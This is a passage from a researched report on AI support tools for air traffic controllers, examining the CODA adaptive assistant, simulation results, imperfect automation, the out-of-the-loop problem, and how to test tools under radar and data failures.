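| 5 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | Proactive-Strong |
| 7 | 2, 3 | 2.4 | 0.8 | Proactive-Strong |
| 8 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | Proactive-Strong |
| 9 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0.4 | Proactive-Light |

The choice of weights affects how early CODA starts to help. Traffic that is low now but will soon be high scores only 1.8, so CODA stays in Manual until the aircraft start to arrive. Swapping the weights would raise the score to 2.2 and bring help earlier, but would also cause more false starts when the prediction is wrong.

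### Unstable switching and mode confusion

CODA uses separate thresholds for raising and lowering assistance so that brief changes in traffic don't make it switch back and forth between levels. At minute 7 in the example, traffic eases briefly and the score falls to 2.4. With a single threshold of 2.6 and no waiting time, CODA would drop to Proactive-Light and return to Proactive-Strong a minute later. A home thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

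Frequent changes are harmful because each one alters who is responsible for what. A controller who believes CODA is in Proactive-Strong will expect it to do a pending task by itself. If CODA has dropped to Proactive-Light, it will wait for approval, and nobody will do the task. This kind of mode confusion has contributed to aircraft accidents. When an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992, a leading explanation was that the pilots had meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode, in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute.

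In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues present 14 rules they drew up earlier in the project. One is to avoid frequent changes, though they added that the maximum frequency still needed scientific support. Others require the display to show the current mode and announce every change.

CODA's waiting times prevent rapid switching between modes but also delay help, so it is better suited to longer failures. In a 90-second outage like those at Newark, a one-minute wait would leave 30 seconds of extra assistance during the outage, and CODA would then stay in the higher mode for at least two minutes after the trouble had passed.

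### Losing the mental-state data

At minute 9, the sensors become unreliable, perhaps because an electrode has slipped. CODA cannot enter or remain in Proactive-Strong without a reliable mental-state estimate, so it drops to Proactive-Light at once, although the traffic is as heavy as before. The controller must now approve tasks that CODA had been taking on by itself.

The caution is reasonable, since a system that acts first and informs the controller afterwards needs better evidence that the controller is overloaded. But EEG recordings are likely to be noisier during a failure, so the mode that requires the least from the controller may become unavailable just when the work increases.

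Veyrié and colleagues are less clear about what should happen in Proactive-Light when the data become unreliable. In one passage, CODA either stays in Proactive-Light or drops to Manual, depending on the chosen safety policy. In their list of transitions, it drops to Manual, but traffic alone can raise it again. Taken literally, the list would put CODA in Manual at minute 9 or soon after, then back in Proactive-Light a minute later. If the drop applied for as long as the data stayed bad, CODA would keep switching between the two. Staying in Proactive-Light would be simpler and would avoid the switching that the waiting times are meant to prevent.

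In daily use, CODA might have no mental-state data, since the French controllers surveyed in 2023 found brain-recording headsets almost completely unacceptable. Without sensors that controllers will wear, CODA cannot reach Proactive-Strong and can only react to traffic and tasks, asking permission each time.

### Two problems with the highest score

Because the overall score is simply the highest of the three scores, moderate problems do not add up. Medium traffic, medium task load and a moderately strained controller together score 2.0, the same as medium traffic alone. The score therefore does not reflect the build-up of small problems that the retired Californian controllers described.

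The formula also allows a high mental-state score to increase assistance even when the other scores are low. Suppose a drowsy controller is watching three aircraft. If traffic and task load score 1.0 and mental state scores 3.0, CODA moves to Proactive-Strong and takes work from someone who is already struggling to stay alert. Veyrié and colleagues write elsewhere that a strained mental state should support more assistance when traffic or task load is also high. That rule is better, but their formula does not enforce it.

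A decision tree offers another way to check the policy. The policy's three inputs, each with three current and three predicted levels, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, too many for anyone to learn. The researchers condensed these into a tree that leads to a recommendation of more automation, less, or no change after at most four questions. The path through the tree also explains the recommendation, for example "traffic predicted to be high".

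Veyrié and colleagues also collected 215 judgements of what CODA should do in sample situations. Some came from expert controllers, but others came from students and the project's own partners, so the researchers treat the judgements only as early design input.

### Less to hand over when the need is greatest

The main difficulty in degraded operations is that the events that raise a controller's workload also prevent tasks from being delegated. When software detects that BAW123 may climb through AEU666's height, the detection can raise CODA's traffic level and move CODA towards a more active mode. But CODA is then no longer allowed to help with either aircraft, so even a routine transponder change for BAW123 stays with the controller.

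Failures and emergencies limit CODA's help more broadly. The controller handles transponder changes that are part of an abnormal or degraded situation needing immediate judgement, handovers with unusual transfer conditions or doubtful radio contact, and information about abnormal conditions. The controller also handles all emergencies. The design does not ban all help during a failure, so routine tasks for unaffected aircraft might still qualify, but there would be fewer such tasks.

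The earlier hypothetical failure, in which 12 aircraft each need 32 seconds of extra attention within ten minutes, illustrates the size of the problem. Suppose each aircraft also has one routine task that takes the controller 10 seconds. In normal conditions, two aircraft are in a possible conflict and the other ten qualify for help, but after the failure only four aircraft qualify.

| Over ten minutes | Normal | After the failure |
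|---|---|---|
| Controller's total work | 330 s | 714 s |
| Aircraft that qualify for help | 10 | 4 |
| Work CODA could take | 100 s | 40 s |
| Work left for the controller | 230 s | 674 s |

CODA could take 30% of the work in normal conditions but only 6% after the failure. The controller would still have 674 seconds of work to do in 600 seconds, not counting the time spent approving recommendations.

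Veyrié and colleagues have good reasons for the exclusions. Detecting conflicts is closely tied to watching the traffic and choosing solutions, so handing over detection would make controllers worse at both. They also worry that controllers would come to rely on the software and lose their monitoring skills. Marsman and colleagues add that the number and difficulty of CODA's tasks should be limited so that the controller could safely take them all back if it failed.

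Another reason is that software cannot detect the controller's whole plan. The controller may be delaying an instruction on purpose, waiting for a pilot's readback, or still negotiating with the next sector. Taking an action that the software classifies as overdue could interfere with any of these, and such situations are more common during a disruption.

A 2005 study by David Kaber and colleagues provides some independent support for keeping adaptive automation to simple work. They reported that people in a simplified air traffic simulation adapted better to the automation when it gathered information or carried out actions than when it took over planning and decisions.

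The exclusions are sound, but they mean that having CODA available does not justify accepting extra aircraft into a degraded sector. CODA is better suited to problems that leave plenty of ordinary traffic, such as satellite navigation interference affecting a few flights. When a storm arrives as forecast, CODA could handle routine tasks during the last calm half hour before it.

Under the project's broader first plans, the assistant might also have switched on other AI tools or asked for the sector to be split between two controllers, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. If a second controller and a working position were available, splitting the sector would share out conflicts and emergencies as well as routine tasks.

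Displaying the number of tasks CODA can currently take on would be more informative than displaying the name of its mode. "Proactive-Strong" suggests a great deal of help, but after a failure CODA might be in that mode while being allowed to do almost nothing.

### What controllers asked for

CODA's researchers held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024. Eight expert controllers took part, all instructors with more than 15 years' experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students. The aim of the first workshop was to find tasks worth delegating and situations where help would be unsafe. In the other two, participants reviewed prototypes.

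The most specific requests came from the final workshop, which only two experts attended. These requests are useful design advice but weak evidence of what most controllers want.

The experts objected most firmly to the prototype's five-second veto window in Proactive-Strong, which they called much too short. They thought 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. Reading out an instruction and hearing the pilot repeat it can easily take 10 seconds, so a five-second window could open and close during a single exchange. The experts also wanted to be able to take a task back at any point before CODA had started on it.

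The two controllers wanted to know about mode changes well in advance. Controllers plan several minutes ahead, and these two asked to see five or six minutes into the future. One comment was that "three minutes becomes uncomfortable".

The controllers preferred to see their mental state as a single word, such as "FATIGUE", with details on request, rather than as a constantly changing reading. A continuous display of their own stress could easily give them something else to worry about. They also proposed alerting the supervisor when a controller was overloaded or tired. That may be unpopular with other controllers, given how strongly the French controllers objected to supervisors seeing data from body sensors.

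The experts also said they could not see what CODA was doing and did not understand some of its task codes. They wanted its information on the radar display, with a symbol beside anything it had changed. The researchers agree in principle, but point out that integration could add clutter, complicate certification and make CODA's advice look like ordinary system data.

The experts did not want to lose time checking the assistant's work, and suggested demonstrating its value in five to ten minutes of heavy traffic. They also warned that controllers should use it in moderation to keep their skills.

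Before these prototypes, Marsman and colleagues consulted three former controllers, who pointed out that some stress makes controllers more efficient. A system that responds to every rise in stress would interfere with people who are coping well, so the 14 rules require CODA to consider whether the controller's actions are effective. Effectiveness is harder to assess than heart rate, especially during a failure, when a good controller may deliberately let minor tasks wait.

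### The March 2025 simulation

Four controllers tested CODA in a simulator in Madrid from 17 to 21 March 2025. Bonelli describes three traffic patterns: a steady increase, a gradual decrease after a busy period, and two sudden peaks with medium traffic between them. None of the three included an equipment failure.

The test delegated complete flights, whereas the design that Veyrié and colleagues describe delegates individual routine tasks. At the lower level of autonomy, the controller had to approve each flight that CODA proposed to hand over. At the higher level, selected flights went to the AI automatically and the controller could take them back. A yellow circle on the radar display marked the flights under AI control.

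CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains that another controller would play the part of the AI, which had not been built, from a second console. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz test. It is a sensible way to study delegation before the software exists, but it means that the participants were sharing their traffic with a trained controller.

Bonelli reports fewer conflicts during peak traffic, better vigilance and situation awareness, and less stress and fatigue. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. Efficiency improved slightly, but the number of flights handled did not measurably change.

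The fall in conflicts is encouraging but is weak evidence that the AI helped, because a second controller might prevent some conflicts at busy times even without AI. It does suggest that CODA's way of dividing the flights did not cancel out the benefit of the second controller. The slides do not give the number of conflicts, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

The workload result is weak evidence in either direction. If four controllers each provide one comparison, with CODA and without it, all four results will point the same way by chance one time in eight. The usual threshold for statistical significance is one in twenty, so even four improvements out of four would not be significant in a simple test of this kind. Several runs per controller would help, but still only a large effect would be likely to show up.

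The equipment may also have added work. Connecting CODA to the simulator made the simulator unstable, so the project planned to run the two separately. CODA's information went on an extra screen, although experts at the workshops had warned against dividing controllers' attention this way. Because the software could not read the controller's actions from the simulator, it relied on entries in a tablet application. CODA would propose flights five to two minutes before they entered the sector, and the later proposals would fall within the period the experts found uncomfortable.

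CODA's *Our Third Newsletter is Out* reports that limited data reduced the accuracy of the first model, which was designed to list a controller's upcoming tasks in order. The version used in the simulation gave the probability of each task over the next five minutes. The simulation also used a simplified rule for triggering assistance, so the weighted scores and waiting times described above have not yet been fully tested.

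In a July 2025 web post, CODA reported improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, but Bonelli's slides for the project report no significant change in workload. Both could be true, because the post summarizes a workshop and two simulations together, and a small average improvement may also have fallen short of statistical significance.

The slides are probably more reliable because they concern this simulation specifically and explain why workload did not fall. Confirming this would require the workload figures for each controller and run. Those may be in the full validation report, which CODA's *Technical results accomplished* (2025) announced that November.

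### Help triggered by brain activity

Earlier experiments more clearly support using brain signals as a trigger. In 2016, Pietro Aricò and colleagues reported a simulation in Toulouse in which 12 student controllers managed traffic with and without adaptive support. A computer calculated each student's workload from EEG in real time and switched the support on when workload passed a threshold. The support came on mostly in demanding periods and generally stayed off when workload was low. The students' workload was lower when the support was available.

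That is a better workload result than CODA's, and it comes from three times as many participants. But they were students, who may have had more to gain from help than experienced controllers. The experiment also compared adaptive support only with no support, so it could not show whether the EEG trigger was better than leaving the support on all the time or switching it on whenever the sector held more than a certain number of aircraft.

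In 2019, Gianluca Di Flumeri, Aricò and other colleagues studied the opposite problem, that people tend to become less attentive when supervising a highly automated system. They had 14 working controllers supervise such a system. When EEG and eye tracking indicated that a controller's vigilance was falling, the system changed the level of automation to involve the controller more. Controllers stayed more vigilant than in a session without the adaptation, and performance measures and the controllers' own ratings were consistent with this.

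| | Aricò and colleagues, 2016 | Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2019 | CODA, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 student controllers | 14 working controllers | 4 controllers |
| Trigger | EEG workload | EEG and eye-tracking vigilance | Simplified rule using traffic, tasks and mental state |
| Response | Support switched on | More involvement for the controller | Flights handed to a simulated AI |
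| Main result | Lower workload | Better vigilance | Fewer conflicts at peaks, no significant change in workload |

The 2016 system addressed overload, which calls for more help, and the 2019 system addressed inattention, which calls for more involvement. CODA combines workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance into one mental-state level, and a high level calls for more automation whatever the cause. Keeping overload and low vigilance separate would let it give a drowsy controller more involvement instead of more automation.

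Neither earlier experiment shows how an EEG trigger would perform after a radar failure, when the controller's sudden anxiety and movement could distort the readings. Traffic and task counts are cruder, but the controller's movement does not distort them.

### Who should switch the help on

Researchers call automation adaptive when the system decides to change how much it does, and adaptable when the person decides. CODA mixes the two, since the system proposes or starts a change and the controller can approve it, veto it, take a task back or return to Manual. In the version that Marsman and colleagues described, the controller could not yet override the system.

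The argument for letting the system decide is that overloaded controllers tend not to use their tools, as happened in Willems and Heiney's experiment and in the busiest Atlanta run. To switch on help, a controller has to notice the need for it, choose a level and activate it, all while having no attention to spare.

However, the controller knows the plan and won't be surprised by a change they chose. Letting the controller choose when to get help also requires no headset, threshold or prediction.

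A comparison from another field slightly supports letting people choose the level of automation themselves. In 2012, Juergen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell had 36 people run a simulated industrial process, in quiet and in loud noise. Some chose the level themselves, while for others the system changed it in response to events or to their performance. No arrangement gave clearly better results, but people who chose for themselves were more confident and managed the system more actively. Those whose automation followed their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

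The participants were not controllers, and a noisy room is a mild stress compared with losing the radar. Still, the experiment gives no reason to assume that automatic switching reduces workload, even under stress. Veyrié and colleagues recommend comparing CODA's adaptive modes with a fixed one, which would test this directly.

When controllers can see a problem coming, they can decide in advance what the assistant should do. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed that people delegate to automation the way a sports captain calls a rehearsed play. Before a forecast storm, the controller could tell the assistant to prepare handovers for all flights well clear of the weather. The controller still makes the decision, but makes it while there is time to think and does not have to switch anything on at the busiest moment.

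A sudden failure leaves no time for such preparation. The assistant could then stay in its current mode, with one button to return everything to Manual, so that the controller does not have to follow changes in the software while rebuilding the traffic picture. In a two-person team, the planning controller might be better placed to decide whether the assistant should help more.

Supervisors can also adapt the work to the controller by changing who works where. Trampitsch-Vink reports in *Automate to illuminate* that Austro Control uses live data to calculate performance and fatigue risks when it plans staffing and sectors. Indicators of this kind draw on traffic complexity, recent workload, the time of day, and how long a controller has worked since the last break, so the controller doesn't need to wear a headset. A supervisor who sees the risk rising can bring in a rested controller or open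 another sector, which also helps with the conflicts and emergencies that CODA has to leave to the controller.

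## When the AI has bad data or stops working

When software that does part of a controller's work fails, the controller has to take that work back, often without warning. The added workload depends on whether the software stops, keeps running on bad data, or fails along with other equipment.

### Four kinds of failure

| Failure | What the controller sees | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| The tool is plainly unavailable | A blank panel, or a message that the tool has stopped | Doing the tool's tasks by hand |
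| The tool is silently wrong | A normal display | None at first, then a late conflict to solve and earlier suggestions to recheck |
| The tool has old or partial data | Warning marks on some aircraft, or suggestions for only some of them | Working out which suggestions still hold, and confirming positions and heights by radio |
| The tool fails along with the radar, radio or network | Several systems stopping or flickering at once | The tool's tasks, on top of everything the equipment failure adds |

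The easiest failure to cope with is a tool that is clearly unavailable, provided the sector holds no more traffic than the controller could handle without it. In slides on their 2017 review, Edwards and Lee ask what happens if it holds more. In the made-up normal hour used earlier, each aircraft took 66 seconds of the controller's time, including its share of the conflicts. Automatic label filling and good conflict suggestions might cut that to about 55 seconds. Under EUROCONTROL's 70% threshold, managers could then accept 45 aircraft an hour instead of 38. If both tools stopped while 45 aircraft an hour kept arriving, the controller's tasks would fill more than 80% of the hour, well into overload. The real figure would probably be higher, because conflicts tend to increase faster than the number of aircraft.

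Silent errors are harder to handle because nothing prompts the controller to check. *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that included such errors. Twenty professional controllers in Toulouse worked for eight minutes with a full set of tools, including one that adjusted aircraft speeds to prevent conflicts, then eight minutes without the tools and eight with faulty versions. The faulty software marked some aircraft as managed without solving their conflict, and sometimes listed upcoming conflicts that made no sense. Unlike a nonsensical list, a false "managed" mark gives the controller no reason for doubt because it looks exactly like a true one. The researchers were testing a measure of controllers' mental state, so the study is more useful as a model for testing silent failures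 than as evidence of how often controllers catch them.

Machine learning adds another source of silent error. A model trained mostly on ordinary traffic will still produce suggestions in a storm unlike any in its training data, and the bad suggestions may look no different from the good ones. Once the controller finds one error, the earlier suggestions are also in doubt. Rechecking six of them at 20 seconds each would take two minutes, and the controller would also have to deal with the conflict that revealed the error.

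Partial data can make a bad suggestion look safe. If one of the sector's 12 aircraft has dropped out, the software may recommend a turn that appears clear only because the aircraft in the way is missing from the data.

A backup does not help if it shares the main system's weakness. In August 2023, a flight plan that NATS's software could not process stopped both the main flight-plan system and its backup within about 20 seconds, because both ran the same software on the same data. Neither used AI, but two copies of an AI tool could fail in the same way. If both copies had relied on the network that failed in the American outage of November 2026, both would have lost their data. A simpler tool with its own data source would be a better backup, even if its suggestions were cruder.

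### How a small error spoils a prediction

At 480 knots, an aircraft flies 80 nautical miles in ten minutes. If the software has its speed wrong by 2%, the aircraft will be 1.6 miles from its predicted position after those ten minutes. A 5% error puts it 4 miles away. A poor wind forecast alone can cause errors this large. An unexpected 10 knots of tailwind raises ground speed by about 2%, and 24 knots raises it by 5%.

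The effect on separation depends on the aircraft's paths. If one follows another along the same track in the same wind, both predictions are wrong by about the same amount, so the predicted distance between them hardly changes. If they cross at right angles at equal speeds, a 4-mile error in one aircraft's predicted position changes their predicted closest distance by about 2.8 miles (4 ÷ √2).

Suppose the software gives an alert whenever it predicts that two crossing aircraft will pass less than 5 miles apart:

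| Predicted closest distance | Actual distance with a 2% error | Actual distance with a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 miles, so an alert | 1.9 to 4.1 miles: a real conflict | 0.2 to 5.8 miles: possibly a false alert |
| 7 miles, so no alert | 5.9 to 8.1 miles: safe | 4.2 to 9.8 miles: possibly a missed conflict |

Designers can reduce missed conflicts by widening the margin. An alert at 7.8 miles would cover the 5% error, but if all passing distances are equally common, it would also produce over 50% more alerts, and most of the extra ones would be false. The planned Maastricht system reduces this problem by using a wider margin for predictions further ahead.

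Bad data also lead to bad suggestions. In *Case study*, Bienert, Mercer and colleagues give the example of an aircraft due to arrive 90 seconds early with a tailwind stronger than forecast. The software underestimates how early the aircraft will be and suggests too small a speed reduction. A few minutes later the predicted arrival time changes, and the controller may have to slow the aircraft again. If the tailwind is instead weaker than forecast, the software suggests slowing the aircraft too much, and the controller may have to give a second instruction to correct that.

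### NASA's simulation with flawed predictions

That example comes from a NASA simulation in January 2013, which also produced the comparison of Alpha and Zulu. The researchers wanted to find out how inaccurate predictions could get before controllers could no longer use the tools. In *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Air Traffic Controller Performance*, Mercer, Bienert and colleagues describe four retired controllers working in two separate pairs on identical arrivals to Atlanta. The wind forecast was wrong by up to 30 knots in the main runs and 40 in two later ones. The software's predictions of how aircraft would climb and descend were also off by around 5% or 25%.

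In the 12 main runs, the controllers delivered 578 of 598 aircraft (97%) within 25 seconds of schedule. Average workload stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 on a six-point scale, whatever the size of the prediction errors. Heavier traffic delays raised workload more than the errors did.

Controllers seemed to do better with flawed tools than with very few tools. In two later runs with only basic equipment, they delivered 87% of aircraft on time and rated their workload at 3.3, compared with at least 94% and about 2.7 with more tools. The basic-equipment runs came near the end of the week, after the controllers had grown used to the tools, so part of the difference may be because the tools were hard to give up.

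The safety results are less reassuring. Aircraft came too close to each other five times in the simulation, always in runs with large errors in both wind and aircraft performance. Mercer and colleagues suggest that correcting for bad predictions may have distracted the controllers from other aircraft. The evidence for this plausible explanation is weak. Two of the five events happened in a run with only the basic equipment, when controllers had few predictions to correct. None happened in the two runs with the largest wind error. All five occurred in the two harder traffic scenarios, and two involved the same controller and the same pair of aircraft.

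The errors were also unusually easy to learn. *Controller Strategies for Automation Tool Use*, by Morey, Prevôt and colleagues, reports that each error stayed constant for a 55-minute run and that the researchers told controllers beforehand what kind to expect. A controller who saw the first few aircraft arrive late could allow for the same delay with the rest. Mercer and colleagues believe that automation need not be perfect, "just predictable", but a failing radar feed or a growing storm is not predictable in that way. Mercer and colleagues also warn that a system sending instructions straight to the cockpit would have no controller to correct its errors.

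In *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude* (Hunt, 2013), one of the four controllers stopped using the speed suggestions after the second run. The controller complained that the tool was "jumping all over the place" and said this happened even in runs without added errors, so accurate data alone would not have kept this controller using it.

Controllers can also create bad data by working around a tool. One pair of controllers often planned a route with the software but then gave the pilot headings, which limited their exposure to its errors. But if the software does not have the controller's real plan, it may look for conflicts along the wrong path. Overloaded controllers tend to revert to headings, so the software's predictions may get worse as workload rises.

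### When the tool misses a conflict

Controllers can see that an arrival time is wrong as the aircraft approaches, but they may not notice a missed conflict until it is nearly too late. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) tested a conflict detection tool with experienced controllers in simulated traffic where pilots chose their own routes. The tool improved performance and reduced mental workload when it was reliable, but when it was imperfect, controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict than they were without it.

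Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a similar pattern in traffic where some pilots kept their own aircraft separated and controllers handled the rest. In their fuller 2010 journal article, 12 fully qualified controllers each worked four 30-minute scenarios. They detected conflicts faster and more accurately with reliable automation than by hand. When the automation was unreliable, they detected only 25% of conflicts if it was prone to misses and 50% if it was prone to false alarms. These percentages are rough because there were so few controllers, and the 2007 paper calls the difference between the two kinds of error marginal.

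The controllers also felt more confident about working without the tool when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. They apparently noticed that it was unreliable, but performance still dropped.

These results do not mean that controllers are always better off without an imperfect tool. Overall detection depends on how many conflicts the tool finds and how many of its misses the controller catches:

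share of conflicts caught = share the tool finds + (share the tool misses × share of those the controller catches)

Suppose a controller working alone catches 90% of conflicts in time, but with the tool catches only a quarter of the ones it misses:

| Conflicts the tool finds | Conflicts caught overall |
|---|---|
| 98% | 98.5% |
| 87% | about 90% |
| 80% | 85% |

The tool helps at its normal reliability of 98%, but does harm if bad data push it below about 87%. If training enabled the controller to catch half of its misses, the tool would still be worth having above 80%. Both thresholds are higher than the 70% reliability that the FAA's handbook recommends for suggestions, though their exact values depend on the made-up 90% figure.

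### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who passively supervise automation respond more slowly and less well when they must take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. A controller separating aircraft by hand keeps projecting their paths, and so remembers that BAW123 is at 32,000 feet because of AEU666. A controller watching software do the same job sees the same symbols but has less reason to project the paths. If the software stops, that controller has to work out its plan while the aircraft keep moving.

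Developers often overlook this because they assume that a machine simply replaces part of a person's work. Di Flumeri and colleagues call this assumption the "substitution myth" in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (2019). In practice, the person's job changes to monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman compared active control with monitoring in 2001, with 14 certified controllers. In heavy traffic, the controllers took almost twice as long to detect a conflict when they were only monitoring, according to a summary titled *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*.

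In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called the wider difficulty the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over the routine work that keeps people's skills up, but leaves them to handle the situations it cannot. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg point out in *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* that taking over may require more time than doing the job without automation from the start, because the person has to understand both the situation and what the machine was doing about it.

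In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments and found that more automation tended to lower workload and improve routine performance, but worsened situation awareness and recovery from failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It is an argument against tools that make normal work very easy.

A newer experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), supports part of the argument. In it, 204 students worked on a simplified air traffic simulation for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software resolved conflicts by itself, while for the others it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths and left them to decide whether a conflict existed. In both groups, the software handled 24 of 30 conflicts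 correctly and failed on the other six. Students who had been deciding for themselves resolved those six faster.

The students also resolved fewer of the conflicts the software missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average. This is a bad sign for degraded operations, since a tool is likely to fail when the controller is already busy. The effect of trust is less clear. Students who trusted the software more than usual resolved more of the conflicts it missed, but in the team's previous study, rising trust made people slower to respond.

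Real controllers have far more practice than the students, which should help them recover. But they would probably see far fewer failures than the students, who had one every 15 minutes, so each would surprise them more.

Griffiths and colleagues mention studies that did not find the lumberjack effect, and Nylin and colleagues cite an argument by Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning that the level of automation is a poor guide to workload in complex jobs. The effect is still a good reason to test recovery directly. A tool that lowers workload in normal traffic might leave the controller either rested or badly informed when it fails, and a workload rating taken before the failure cannot show which.

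### Keeping controllers able to take over

One remedy is to keep controllers active by returning some decisions to them at intervals. In Di Flumeri and colleagues' experiment, greater involvement helped controllers stay vigilant. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies of adaptive automation from several industries and found that it modestly improved how well people handled failures and noticed critical events. The average gain was 0.30 standard deviations, so about 62% of people using adaptive automation would do better than the average person without it. However, the true effect could be close to zero, and according to some of the studies, people may fail to take over if the automation changes unexpectedly.

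Practising manual work is another remedy. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024) found that people who were better at detecting conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when automation failed. Much of the variation between people had other causes, and the study did not test whether extra practice would help. Direct evidence on skill loss is scarce. None of the studies Johnson reviewed measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Only two tested manual performance after people had used adaptive automation. One found no difference, and the other found a slight decline.

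Practising without the tools is still sensible, because a controller who hasn't done so has little to fall back on. Switching the tools off in light traffic would also give bored controllers more to do, but it would not prepare them for a surprise failure in heavy traffic. They can rehearse that safely only in a simulator, and the exercises should include tools that give wrong information without warning as well as tools that go blank.

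Designers can also limit automation to selected tasks, as CODA's designers did by leaving conflicts to the controller. This reduces the tool's benefit in normal traffic but gives the controller less to take over when it fails, which is usually worthwhile if the tool is likely to lose its data in a disruption. A controller can still know how the aircraft will stay apart after losing a speech recognition tool that fills in labels, but not after losing a tool that has been separating them.

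### Handing work back

The controller first needs to know that the tool's data have become less reliable. Marking old positions and uncertain heights can show this, but the software could also measure its own errors. If an aircraft flies 5% faster than predicted, it will be 0.8 miles ahead of its predicted position after two minutes. If the software had predicted a conflict ten minutes ahead, it could compare the two positions and detect the error with eight minutes left. If every aircraft on the same track was ahead by a similar amount, the likely cause would be a wrong wind forecast.

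Morey and colleagues propose using observed errors in this way to adjust the delay times and other information that controllers see. Their simulation showed how controllers cope with bad predictions but did not test the proposed display. Self-checking also cannot detect a false height if it comes from the software's only source, so the controller still has to check with the pilot.

Early warning gives the controller time to take over before a function stops. CODA's experts wanted five or six minutes' notice, which is realistic for an approaching storm or a slowly worsening forecast but not for a severed cable. Controllers have not yet tested how much notice they need to take over from an AI tool during a real loss of data.

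When there is time, software can withdraw functions in a fixed order, so that the controller does not lose everything at once. CODA's rule of dropping to a less active mode when its sensor data become unreliable is a simple version. For a radar feed that is getting worse, a reasonable order might be:

| Order | Function withdrawn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Actions the software takes without approval | Nobody checks them before they take effect |
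| 2 | Suggested turns and speeds | They need accurate positions |
| 3 | Suggested levels | They depend mainly on height, which the controller can confirm by radio |
| 4 | Conflict alerts | They remain useful for aircraft with good data, if the display shows which ones they cover |
| 5 | Automatic recording of spoken instructions | It needs little radar data, though the controller should confirm each entry once the aircraft list is out of date |

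This order is a design proposal, and it would have to change with the fault. If the altitude data were unreliable but the position data were good, the system should withdraw suggested levels before suggested turns. Controllers would need training on each version of the order, so a centre could manage only a few. Borghini and colleagues removed all their tools at once, and no published study appears to have compared that with a staged withdrawal. Such a comparison would be straightforward to run in a simulator.

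Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden have designed a method for software that reaches the limit of what it may decide alone. In their Autonomy Degradation Workspace, the software asks the controller a question instead of handing over the whole problem. Nylin and colleagues imagine a future system that separates aircraft while the controller sets goals and makes longer-term plans. Two aircraft, SAS123 and KLM456, are going to pass too close together. The most efficient solution is to turn SAS123 right, but that would bring it 1.7 miles closer to the next sector than the rules allow. The software cannot negotiate an exception with that sector. It proceeds in four steps:

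1. It identifies that it needs the controller's help.
2. It decides whether, when and how to ask, using eye tracking and the controller's use of the system to judge how busy the controller is.
3. The controller reads the question and answers it, perhaps after calling the next sector.
4. The software turns SAS123 right if the controller agrees, or left, by a longer route, if not.

The software requests permission for SAS123 to fly closer to the boundary than usual and reports that it has found no conflicting traffic on the other side. The question "Should I turn SAS123 left or right?" would force the controller to study the conflict.

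The software also has a limited time in which to ask. If it needs an answer by 10:10 and the designers always allow the controller two minutes to reply, it must ask by 10:08. The controller can also set the earliest time for questions, say seven minutes before the answer is due, or 10:03 in this case. If the software finds no suitable moment between 10:03 and 10:08, it doesn't ask and turns the aircraft left. It does the same if the controller doesn't reply, so an overloaded controller can ignore the question, and the aircraft will fly a few extra miles.

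This safe default is the design's best feature, and designers could use it in simpler tools. But the researchers have only modelled the method with a scripted scenario in a simulator, and have not tested it with controllers. It also works only if the software detects its own limits, so it offers no protection against errors the software does not detect. Nylin and colleagues intend it for non-critical situations, and leave critical ones to alarms and backup systems.

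## Testing and approving support for degraded operations

Researchers have tested most AI support tools for controllers in normal traffic. Those who simulated failures mostly made the tool unreliable but left the radar and radio working. A centre deciding whether to use a tool in a real outage needs to know whether it helps controllers cope when the equipment and the tool's data fail together.

### A test with four conditions

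To find out, each controller could work similar traffic in four simulated runs. The made-up ratings below show workload during the busiest five minutes, on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Without the tool | With the tool | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operations | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Radar failure | 8.5 | 8.2 | 0.3 |

The 0.3-point benefit during the radar failure answers the centre's question. Subtracting the normal benefit shows how badly a test in normal traffic would have misled the centre:

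change in benefit = 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7

The normal runs are still necessary, because if the tool gave no benefit in those either, the controllers might not have learned to use it.

Simulator tests must include the same failure with and without the tool, and the failure must affect the tool's data as well as the controller's display. If the tool kept receiving perfect positions from the simulator, it would appear to perform far better than any tool a centre could install. Both runs should also include the traffic restrictions that managers would impose, starting after a realistic delay.

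Surprise is difficult to reproduce because a controller who has met one failure will expect another. Varying the order of the runs helps. Four runs can go in 24 orders, so 24 controllers could each follow a different one, and half would have the tool when they met their first failure. Researchers can also add uneventful runs and vary when the failure starts. Comparing only the first failures, 12 with the tool and 12 without, comes closest to testing real surprise, but differences between the two groups of controllers make that comparison less precise.

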